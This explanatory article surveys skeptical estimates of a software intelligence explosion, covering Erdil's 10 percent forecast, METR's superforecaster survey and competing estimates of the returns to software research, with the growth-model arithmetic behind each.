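# Low probability estimates of a software intelligence explosion: Epoch AI researchers, economists and the "normal technology" authors

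## What a software intelligence explosion is, and what its doubters deny

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, call it a "software-only singularity". The statistician I. J. Good described the broader idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in which a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Skeptics of the broader idea have often objected that somebody has to design, manufacture and install each new generation of chips. The software version answers this objection by assuming no new chips, which leaves the question of how far better programs and better data could carry the process alone.

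Proponents worry mostly about the speed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI could become dramatically more capable within months of taking over its own development. Regulators who monitor AI by counting chips would miss much of the change. Many experts think a software intelligence explosion is unlikely, though some of them still expect AI to transform the economy.

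### How the loop runs

Researchers use "software" to mean everything in an AI system apart from the chips: the design of the neural network, the way developers train it, the data they train it on, and the programs that let a finished model use tools or work through a long task. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates a gain in efficiency with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that scores well above the company's older GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took the same amount of computation to train.

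Suppose a company builds a system that can do every task its human researchers do. The company can then run copies of the system on the chips it used for training. Training takes vastly more computation than running one copy, so those chips could run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands for a frontier model of early 2025, by Forethought's estimate. The copies do AI research and find ways to get more out of each chip. The same chips can then run more copies, or copies that think faster or better, and this larger or more capable workforce looks for the next improvement. Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can test more ideas.

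(The head count may flatter the machines. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies amount to only a few thousand experts.)

In a software intelligence explosion, the pace of research keeps rising because each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next round quicker, even though researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. This differs from the one-time increase in pace that comes from replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers, which requires no such feedback.

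### Returns to software research

In the simplest model, whether the loop speeds up or runs down depends only on r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative input doubles efficiency twice, a fourfold gain. If r is 0.5, efficiency goes through only half a doubling, a gain of about 41 percent.

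The threshold is r = 1. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last and slows down if it takes more. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, which is exactly twice as much when r is 1.

This example assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, that twice as many researchers do twice as much work in the same time (an exponent of 1 on parallel work), and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. At r = 1.25, each doubling requires 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last (1.74/2 = 0.87), and the second takes about 10.4 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling requires 2^1.25, or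 about 2.38, times as much research, so it takes about 19 percent longer than the last, and the second takes about 14.3 months.

| Months needed for | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 14.3 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd doubling | 17.0 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 4th doubling | 20.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 5th doubling | 24.0 | 12 | 6.9 |
| First ten doublings together | 295 | 120 | 70 |

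Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. That takes just under six years at r = 1.25 and almost twenty-five at r = 0.8, but the second doubling takes only four months longer at r = 0.8. An observer who saw only the early stages would therefore find it hard to tell the two cases apart. Published estimates of r do not help much yet, because they fall on both sides of 1.

Taken literally, the model packs infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, because the doubling times in the right-hand column shrink in a geometric series that sums to about 93 months. This can't happen in reality. A fixed set of chips can support only so much capability, just as no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a top expert. As software nears the limit, r has to fall, first below 1 and eventually to zero. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion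 be?* (2025) models this decline by subtracting a constant from r at every doubling. It places the limit between six and sixteen factors of ten beyond the first AI that can fully automate the research, and says that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

The worked case also overstates how much additional researchers speed up progress, because they duplicate each other's efforts and, on fixed chips, have to share the computation for experiments. Forethought's central assumption is that doubling the AI workforce raises the pace of research by only about 23 percent. Under that assumption, the threshold stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes about 4 percent less time than the last, rather than 13 percent.

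Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Forethought works through an example with r = 0.7, assuming that the arrival of the AI workforce has already cut the doubling time to one month. The doublings then take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year before progress becomes slow. A skeptic can accept all of this. The Epoch post on software progress accepts a definite speed-up from automated research but still leans against an explosion.

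### When one input runs short

So far the model includes only researchers. Real AI research also needs computation to test ideas, and in this scenario the supply of chips stays fixed. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps, and perhaps a third, because they keep the oven full and burn fewer loaves, but a fiftieth adds nothing. Bakers and ovens have an elasticity below 1, meaning that the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other the owner adds. Butter and cooking oil have an elasticity well above 1, since a cook who runs out of one can use the other. At exactly 1, adding more of the plentiful input can raise output without limit, but each further unit adds less.

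Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, gave two examples of his own in *AGI is still 30 years away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu. A manufacturer short of aluminum can build aircraft from a worse metal and accept that they will burn more fuel. But an army with excellent leadership and only a hundred soldiers will not achieve much.

Much of the argument about a software explosion is over how easily AI researchers can substitute for experimental compute. Forethought assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett find real complementarity, meaning an elasticity below 1, more plausible. In their view, a shortage of chips would constrain the loop even if r looks comfortably high. One reply is that better software also lets the same chips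 run more experiments, but whether this would relieve the shortage enough is an open question.

### Four claims that come apart

People who say "there won't be an intelligence explosion" differ in which of the following claims they deny.

1. AI will soon be able to do all of AI research. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubts this. Real workplaces are messy, he argues, and a picture of research as coding plus reasoning about results leaves most of the mess out. He therefore expects the job of an AI researcher to be not much easier to automate than remote work in general, for which his median is about twenty years.

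2. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates on fixed chips. This is the claim about r and the elasticity of substitution. Someone could expect fully automated AI research next year and still reject it, because the loop might deliver one large speed-up and then fade.

3. The acceleration goes a long way before it stops. An r that starts above 1 could fall below it after a single factor of ten, or after eight. Barnett and Erdil think an early end likely. Forethought, which finds an explosion more likely than not, also thinks it somewhat unlikely that one would squeeze more than ten years of AI progress into one.

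4. The wider economy then changes fast. Brilliant software in a data center does not by itself build factories or persuade a hospital to change how it works.

The claims about automation, acceleration and distance must all hold, so modest doubts about each add up. A hypothetical person who gives the first a 70 percent chance, and each of the next two 70 percent if the earlier ones hold, gives all three together about 34 percent. But the claims are not independent. Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be in a world that reached human-level AI by 2027. Besiroglu answered "quite high", because with so little time to build up computing power, most of the progress in such a world must have come from software. So a low overall probability can rest largely on the belief that full automation is far off, and a skeptic with that belief should raise the estimate substantially if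 automation turns out to be near.

Fast economic change does not need the rest of the chain. Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower rose enormously, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and he thinks growth accelerated because of all these changes together. He and Erdil do expect explosive growth, which in that conversation meant more than 30 percent a year. They think it will come when AI does ordinary work across the economy and people reinvest the proceeds in more chips, data and everything else. In his essay, Erdil calls this broader economic singularity "quite plausible" and the software version unlikely.

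### Who the skeptics are

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, regard AI as a "normal technology" and expect its effects to arrive as fast as people and organizations adopt it. They also doubt that economic change will be fast, which puts their view far from Besiroglu and Erdil's even where both pairs reject a software explosion. Economists who study growth tend to ask which input will still be scarce when another becomes cheap. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, have mostly given their views in surveys, as numbers with short explanations.

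Epoch has published the most detailed skeptical arguments about the loop itself, but it has no official position. Its newsletter posts represent only the views of whoever wrote them, and Erdil says many of his colleagues there expected full automation much sooner than he did. Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch, and Erdil both worked on estimates of the returns to software research. Erdil also worked on the economics of automation. He and Barnett, also a former Epoch researcher, have jointly argued that broad automation will matter more than automated research.

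These three have a commercial interest in the question. In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil launched Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces and tests for training AI, with the stated aim of fully automating the economy (*Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, 2025). Fortune called this a dramatic shift from Epoch, a nonprofit. In the announcement, the founders say they are betting that most of AI's value will come from ordinary labor rather than from "geniuses in a data center", and they put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year. Patel, who interviewed two of the founders at length, disclosed that he is an investor in the company.

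Erdil's essay appeared in Epoch's newsletter nine days after the launch, which is a reason to check its arguments but not to dismiss them. The Epoch post on software progress, whose author is not one of the three founders, also concludes that an explosion is unlikely, mainly because a fixed stock of chips would limit progress.

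## The published probabilities and the events they refer to

Few people who doubt a software intelligence explosion have given a probability. Erdil gave a probability of about 10 percent in April 2025. Four months later, METR published a small survey in which the median superforecaster gave an 8 percent probability to a sharp acceleration in AI progress. These similar figures refer to different events with different deadlines, and neither event is exactly a software intelligence explosion.

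### Erdil's 10 percent

Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress in AI will run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while compute stocks no more than double. He published this estimate on April 26, 2025, so the decade ends in the spring of 2035.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett put the current rate of software progress at three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency rises by 30 to 40 percent in three months. If progress were ten times faster, efficiency would rise 16- to 32-fold in three months, as much as it now does in two and a half years.

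The limit on chips still allows the stock of chips to grow. Erdil and Barnett think experimental compute has also been growing three- to fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes at least six months to double. If "a few months" means three or four, chip purchases could continue at their usual pace and the event would still count, as long as software supplied the acceleration.

Erdil's event also depends only on the speed of progress, not its cause. If AI researchers replaced human ones and research ran ten times faster for four months, then slowed because r was below 1, that would count even though the loop never sustained itself. If r were slightly above 1, a real explosion might build too slowly to reach ten times the old speed before software neared its limits, and that would not count. Erdil treats the event and the "software-only singularity" as roughly equivalent, which is probably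 fine for a rough estimate of 10 percent.

He calls his own three arguments "not very strong". The first is that a researcher's job is hard to automate. The second is that limits on experimental compute and data would hold research back no matter how many AI researchers a company ran. The third is that many software improvements work only at large scale, so there is no reason to expect them to keep coming at the current rate once computing power stops growing. If these arguments fail, he thinks a software-only singularity is about as likely as not.

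That is enough to work backwards. Let f be the chance that the arguments fail, and h the chance of the event if they hold. Then

0.10 = 0.5 × f + h × (1 − f)

If sound arguments would make the event practically impossible, h is zero and f comes out at 0.2. Erdil would then be giving his arguments about an 80 percent chance of holding and a 20 percent chance of failing. If h is 5 percent instead, f drops to about 11 percent. (The even odds are approximate too. Reading "about as likely as not" as 40 percent, with h at zero, moves f up to 25 percent.)

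Three arguments that Erdil finds weak can still add up to 80 percent if any one of them would prevent the event, because all three then have to fail before the even odds apply. If three independent arguments each had a 58 percent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only about 20 percent of the time. Two of Erdil's arguments are largely about computing power, so the three are not independent, and he must have somewhat more faith in at least one of them than this calculation suggests. He says he still has doubts because nobody has settled how complex a researcher's job is, or how far thinking can stand in for compute and data.

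Readers can put their own numbers into the formula. If h is still zero, someone who accepts the even odds but gives the arguments only a 50 percent chance of holding gets 25 percent.

Erdil's 10 percent depends as much on his even odds as on the arguments. He and Barnett also use even odds in their joint essay, basing them on earlier estimates of how quickly software ideas get harder to find. They say that if researchers' effort is the only input that matters, those estimates make a software-only singularity about as likely as not. Erdil does not say that his own even odds come from these estimates, but the resemblance is close. If they do, better estimates of r would change his 10 percent even if nobody changed their mind about compute.

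Erdil also gives about a 30 percent chance to the full automation of remote work within ten years, and he doubts that AI research will be much easier to automate than remote work in general. If AI has something like a 30 percent chance of being able to take over AI research by 2035, and a software explosion needs this to happen first, then his overall 10 percent implies about a one in three chance of an explosion once AI can do the research. That is still a skeptical view, but a much milder one than 10 percent suggests. Erdil does not do this calculation himself, and the implied chance would be lower if he thinks research is somewhat easier to automate than remote work. With a 40 percent chance of automating research, for example, it would be one in four.

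### The superforecasters' 8 percent

The other skeptical number comes from a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). METR measures what AI systems can do on their own. The survey's participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of forecasting AI, whom METR calls experts. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2 percent in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or had a record of high accuracy on a public forecasting site. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a related field, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR warns that these eight do not represent AI experts in general.

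METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would have to be three times as fast as it was in those six years.

Effective compute combines chips and software in one number. METR compares an older model with a newer one by asking how much more computation the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms they had. It assumes they would have had about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice as much computation and its algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

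It is hard to tell when two very different models perform equally well. Researchers have often measured performance by how accurately a model predicts text, but METR thought this would miss the gains from newer training methods, such as those behind reasoning models. It told the forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value, using benchmarks and any other tests they wanted.

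New chips therefore count toward METR's event, and a big enough building program could in principle cause it without a software explosion. But both groups of forecasters thought a significant acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

If chip growth does not speed up, software has to make up the difference. Suppose chips and software each contributed half of the earlier growth, as Erdil and Barnett's figures for recent years roughly suggest. If chips then keep growing at the old rate, software has to advance five times as fast for the total to advance three times as fast. If the stock of chips stops growing, software has to advance six times as fast. METR remarks that maintaining the current rate already requires a pace of investment that may be unsustainable, so even the old rate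 of chip growth may not continue.

The deadline is also tight. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, about sixteen months after METR published the results. An acceleration that started later could still qualify, but it would have to be much sharper. If progress continued at its old rate until mid-2028, it would have to be nine times as fast for the remaining six months. Someone who confidently expected an explosion in 2030 could have answered METR's question with a very low probability.

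The median expert gave the event 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

### What would change the forecasters' minds

METR also asked for probabilities on the assumption that AI had reached various milestones in AI research. When the milestone was AI systems outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent and the experts' median from 20 to 20.5 percent.

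The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 12 points to 2.5, which suggests that the superforecasters' extra skepticism was mostly about whether AI could do such research so soon. If they had mainly doubted that capable AI researchers would speed up progress, learning that these AI researchers existed should not have more than doubled their estimate.

I would not use the superforecasters' medians to work out how likely they thought the milestone was. If the acceleration could not happen without the milestone, medians of 8 percent overall and 18 percent given the milestone would imply a 44 percent chance of reaching it. If the acceleration had a 5 percent chance even without the milestone, they would imply 23 percent. But medians don't have to obey this arithmetic, because the middle forecaster on one question may not be the middle forecaster on the next.

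Even assuming the milestone is reached, the superforecasters thought the acceleration would probably not happen in time. Part of their doubt may be about the deadline. Both groups also considered a stronger assumption, that a panel of experts agrees AI can *replace* human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Since automation is already assumed in this case, those superforecasters seem to doubt the loop itself, or at least its speed.

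The experts' answers are odd in a different way. AI beating humans at month-long projects did not change their median estimate, but a consensus that AI could replace researchers raised it above 50 percent. They evidently saw a large difference between these two abilities, which fits Erdil's view that a researcher's job involves much more than research projects with a clear beginning and end.

Neither group thought it would learn much from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day. Many of the forecasters already expected AI to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027. One put the chance of a score near the level of the best humans at 50 percent or more, but suspected that developers would train for the test. Another thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed to matter most for speeding up research.

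The two groups were furthest apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For all four, the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5 percent and the experts' were above 18 percent. When told to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap did not close. One reason, according to the written explanations, is that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that. The two groups may therefore also have had somewhat different events in mind when they answered 20 and 8 percent.

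The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one expert raising an estimate by one point could have produced the whole move from 20 to 20.5. On several questions, participants disagreed by orders of magnitude. METR calls the results suggestive and says it wanted to understand the disagreement better before surveying a larger group.

In later surveys, superforecasters were not consistently more skeptical than experts about AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. In an earlier round, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts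 and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to predict more progress.

These panels are different from METR's, and an eight-hour task is far short of a month of open-ended research. Still, if doubts about capability kept the superforecasters' estimate at 8 percent in 2025, earlier dates for capable AI are a reason to raise it toward 18 percent. But by October 2026, the last two-year period that could satisfy METR's question was less than three months from starting, so even someone who had become more confident that an explosion would eventually happen could give a lower answer to the same question.

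### Verdicts in words

Other skeptics have given their conclusions without a probability. In their joint Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett write that by default people should regard a software explosion as "an unlikely outcome rather than a likely one". They set no deadline. They also include a "software-biased" singularity, which they don't define but which presumably allows some growth in chips as long as software accounts for most of the progress. That makes the event they call unlikely broader than the software-only version. But they describe the evidence as low-quality and say they cannot rule out that AI research is an unusual field in which the bottlenecks are weak. Any probability from 5 to 35 percent would fit what they wrote.

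Words like "unlikely" and "implausible" also change meaning as other people repeat them. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode notes, Erdil and Besiroglu don't think an intelligence explosion is plausible. Erdil's own estimate is one in ten, and most people would call a house fire plausible at those odds. Besiroglu's "quite high" was conditional on human-level AI by 2027, so it doesn't give his overall probability.

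In a conversation with Erdil that Epoch AI published, Barnett said he was only "maybe 70, 80%" sure that sufficiently capable AI would lead to economic growth of 30 percent a year. His median estimate was 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, for AI to reach that capability and about 20 years, or slightly more, for the growth. This forecast is about the whole economy rather than a software explosion, and it allows for any number of new chips and factories, so it is compatible with his view that a software explosion is unlikely.

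Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give a range of estimates for r instead of a probability for the event. The range extends to both sides of 1, and they say that, at face value, this makes an explosion hard to rule out. The share of the range above 1 is not their probability of an explosion, because they think both the data and the model behind the estimates are flawed. They also point out that r mainly governs what happens in the long run, so it is a poor guide to a burst of a few months like the one in Erdil's forecast.

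Ho also wrote the February 2026 post on software progress that leans against an explosion. In the comments under it on Epoch AI's newsletter, a reader objected to a loosely worded question about whether compute would be a "major bottleneck". The person who replied, who appears to be Ho, suggested asking instead for the probability that training efficiency improves more than 100,000-fold in less than a year. At three- to fourfold a year, an improvement that large would normally take between eight and eleven years. The reader answered that this tested whether progress would be fast and left the question about compute open. The same person agreed and explained that the definition was meant to let people say how much a shortage of compute changes the probability of one specified event, but did not give a probability for that event.

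Epoch appears to have published no probability as an institution. The essays in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, give only their authors' views, so the 10 percent estimate is Erdil's, not Epoch's. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a probability either.

### The estimates side by side

| Who | Event | Deadline | Assuming | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months, while compute stocks grow no more than twofold | Spring 2035 | Nothing further | About 10% |
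| Erdil, April 2025 | A software-only singularity | None stated | His three arguments fail | About even |
| METR's panel, August 2025 | Effective compute, including new chips, grows as much in two years as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024 | End of 2028 | Nothing further | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% (medians) |
| METR's panel, August 2025 | Same | Same | AI outperforms humans at month-long research projects | Experts 20.5%, superforecasters 18% (medians) |
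| METR's panel, August 2025 | Same | Same | Experts agree that AI can replace human researchers | Experts above 50%; some superforecasters much lower |
| Erdil and Barnett | A software-only or software-biased singularity | None stated | Nothing further | "Unlikely" |
| Besiroglu | A software-only singularity | None stated | Human-level AI by 2027 | "Quite high" |
| Ho (apparently), 2026 | Training efficiency improves more than 100,000-fold in under a year | None stated | Nothing further | No probability given |

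Either METR's event or Erdil's could occur without the other. If software advanced five times as fast as usual throughout 2027 and 2028 while growth in chips stayed at its old rate, METR's event would occur but Erdil's would not, because progress would not have reached ten times its normal speed. Three months of progress at ten times the normal speed in 2032 would meet Erdil's definition but come years too late for METR's.

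Both of these futures would fall far short of the 100,000-fold improvement in the last row, which requires progress at or near Erdil's tenfold speed for most of a year instead of a few months. Someone who shares Erdil's views should therefore give it less than 10 percent over the same decade. Many proponents could also consistently call it unlikely, since Forethought itself has doubts about how much progress would fit into a single year.

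## Returns to software research: what the estimates show

Researchers estimate r, the returns to software research, from periods when humans did the research, because there is not yet a loop in which AI does it. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, and assume that AI systems doing the research would follow the same pattern. Their estimates run from about 0.3 to 3.6.

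### The growth model

Skeptics and proponents mostly use the same equation. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise productivity in a whole economy. Let A stand for software efficiency and F for the amount of research going on at a given time. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × F^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at once. If λ is 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β.

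Separating β from λ takes detailed records of progress over time, which few fields have. But two growth rates are enough to give the ratio, as long as both have been steady. Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A while research input grows at a constant rate g_F. In proportional terms, the extra research pushes A's growth rate up by λ × g_F a year, and the increasing difficulty pulls it down by β × g_A. The growth rate stays constant only if these cancel, so β × g_A = λ × g_F, and therefore

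r = λ/β = g_A / g_F

When research grows steadily, the total done so far grows at the same rate, so counting doublings of cumulative research gives the same answer.

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software allows more copies to run, so F rises in proportion to A, and A's growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

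### Chess engines and other software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this model to several kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it improves the engine's rating. Epoch's researchers measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted the rating gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 13 percent chance that r is above 1.

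They also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. For each, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing in the field. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but each estimate rests on a single data point, and none rules out a value below 1. The researchers put more weight on Stockfish.

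Erdil and Barnett base their even odds of a software explosion on this work. The estimates are high compared with those for other fields. For the US economy as a whole, Epoch's researchers estimated a median r of about 0.25.

Those even odds assume that researchers' effort is the only input. This assumption matters because chips and software have historically improved at similar rates. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Besiroglu calling this "a strong coincidence" that also appears in other kinds of software and in the years before deep learning. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try ideas they previously could not. If so, part of the progress attributed to researchers in the model came from better chips, and it would stop when chips stopped improving. Epoch AI concluded that its estimates were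 consistent with a software explosion but not strong evidence for one. It thought growth would probably accelerate if the stock of chips could also grow.

### Papers and OpenAI's budget

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. One compared growth in the number of papers tagged as both natural language processing and deep learning in OpenAlex, a catalog of research, with existing estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given performance has fallen. They made similar estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. For language models, the 90 percent interval in their appendix is also above 1. But the uncertainties are very large, and the three intervals overlap a lot.

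Papers are a poor stand-in for the work of an AI company, where much of the research consists of training models and never gets published. Ho and Whitfill therefore also used OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Research input at OpenAI grew partly because the company hired people and partly because it bought more compute, so its growth is a weighted average:

g_F = compute share × compute growth + staff share × staff growth

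They put compute growth at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold, and staff growth at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year.

The compute share comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That makes the share 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75 percent, and Ho and Whitfill took the average, 0.67. Using a share of spending in this way assumes competitive markets, in which companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. The result is

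g_F = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

### When the chips stop growing

The figure of 0.96 describes a period when compute and staff were both growing. In a software explosion only the researchers multiply. To see what difference this makes, Ho and Whitfill use a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. With K for experimental compute and L for researchers, it is

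F = K^0.67 × L^0.33

If K is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises F by only about 26 percent. The loop then depends on r multiplied by 0.33, the researchers' share, which brings 0.96 down to about 0.32. The same cut puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including the ones from paper counts. (If researchers and compute substitute for each other less easily than this formula allows, the chips eventually set the pace whatever r is.)

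Ho and Whitfill's uncertainty about the compute share hardly affects the 0.96 estimate. The fixed-chip estimate of 0.32 is more sensitive, rising to 0.40 if the share is 59 percent and falling to 0.23 if it is 75 percent.

Even at 0.32, automation could produce a burst of progress before the feedback loop faded. Suppose a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, as Forethought assumes. With Forethought's value of 0.6 for λ and Ho and Whitfill's compute share, software progress immediately speeds up about sixfold. Before automation, efficiency tripled each year, which meant doubling every 7.6 months. The next five doublings take about 1.2, 1.7, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.0 months, so efficiency improves 32-fold in about a year. By the end of the second year, progress has slowed to roughly its original pace.

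The threefold figure may itself be too low. Ho's February 2026 post on software progress puts the rate at around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Keeping Ho and Whitfill's other inputs the same gives these values:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r while compute and staff grow | r on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
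| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Efficiency would have to rise about thirtyfold a year for r to reach 1 on fixed chips, which is within Ho's interval but well above his best guess.

Ho also gives a reason to think all of these values are too high. Some innovations improve efficiency more when developers use more computation. In an experiment he describes in Epoch AI's newsletter, replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 6.3-fold at one scale and 26-fold with thirty times as much computation. A company that discovered nothing new but kept enlarging its training runs would therefore record rising efficiency. In the growth model, this rise counts as a result of research, although it would end once the company stopped adding chips.

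Ho does not know how large this effect is. The effect applies less clearly to progress from better training data, which he thinks accounts for much of the total. He now finds a software explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question. In a footnote, he gives "something like" a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year, in a discussion that takes automated AI research as given.

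### Which way the errors run

The flaws that Ho and Whitfill see in their data and model do not all point the same way.

Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for instance, uses "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision. OpenAI's budget likewise leaves out the academic research the company draws on. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower g_F and raise r. The correction may be small, though, because methods invented outside the large companies may not work at their scale.

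The formula r = g_A / g_F also assumes that software has progressed at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for this is quite weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models. If A's growth rate was rising, λ × g_F must have been larger than β × g_A, so the formula underestimates r. If progress was slowing down, the formula overestimates it.

The growth model also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. In the model, infinitely many researchers would make software infinitely good almost immediately, but real experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The missing limit exaggerates the speed of an explosion more than it biases r. Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which research input and the current quality of software are complements, so suddenly adding many researchers can't raise quality very far at once.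 Ho and Whitfill accept that this deals with the problem, but it makes the model harder to estimate.

Most models of this kind treat an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of AIs, but even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little impact on the world. If making AIs smarter helps research much more than adding copies, the true r could be higher than the estimates. Measuring research output as intelligence could instead lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

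Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion the inputs would grow by factors of ten within a few years, and nobody has observed research under those conditions. Even with existing data, earlier estimates of λ came out above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one alone.

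Staff, compute and efficiency have also all grown together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them caused the progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which investment in compute produces algorithmic progress. It predicts that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, which they find consistent with the record from 2019 to 2025 and with limited experiments. As they acknowledge, their model rules out a software-only singularity from the start. Its fit to the data is therefore not independent evidence against one.

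### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This already allows for a fixed stock of chips, so Ho and Whitfill's comparable figure is 0.32, just below the bottom of Forethought's range. Forethought starts from an Epoch estimate for computer vision and adjusts it in steps:

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
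| Better training makes AI more capable, as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer collect easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software moves closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought's two cuts for fixed hardware reduce r to about 42 percent of its earlier value, while Ho and Whitfill reduce theirs to 33 percent. These reductions are similar, so the disagreement comes mainly from Forethought's two upward adjustments, which together almost triple its estimate. Without them, Forethought's 1.2 would be about 0.4, close to Ho and Whitfill's figure.

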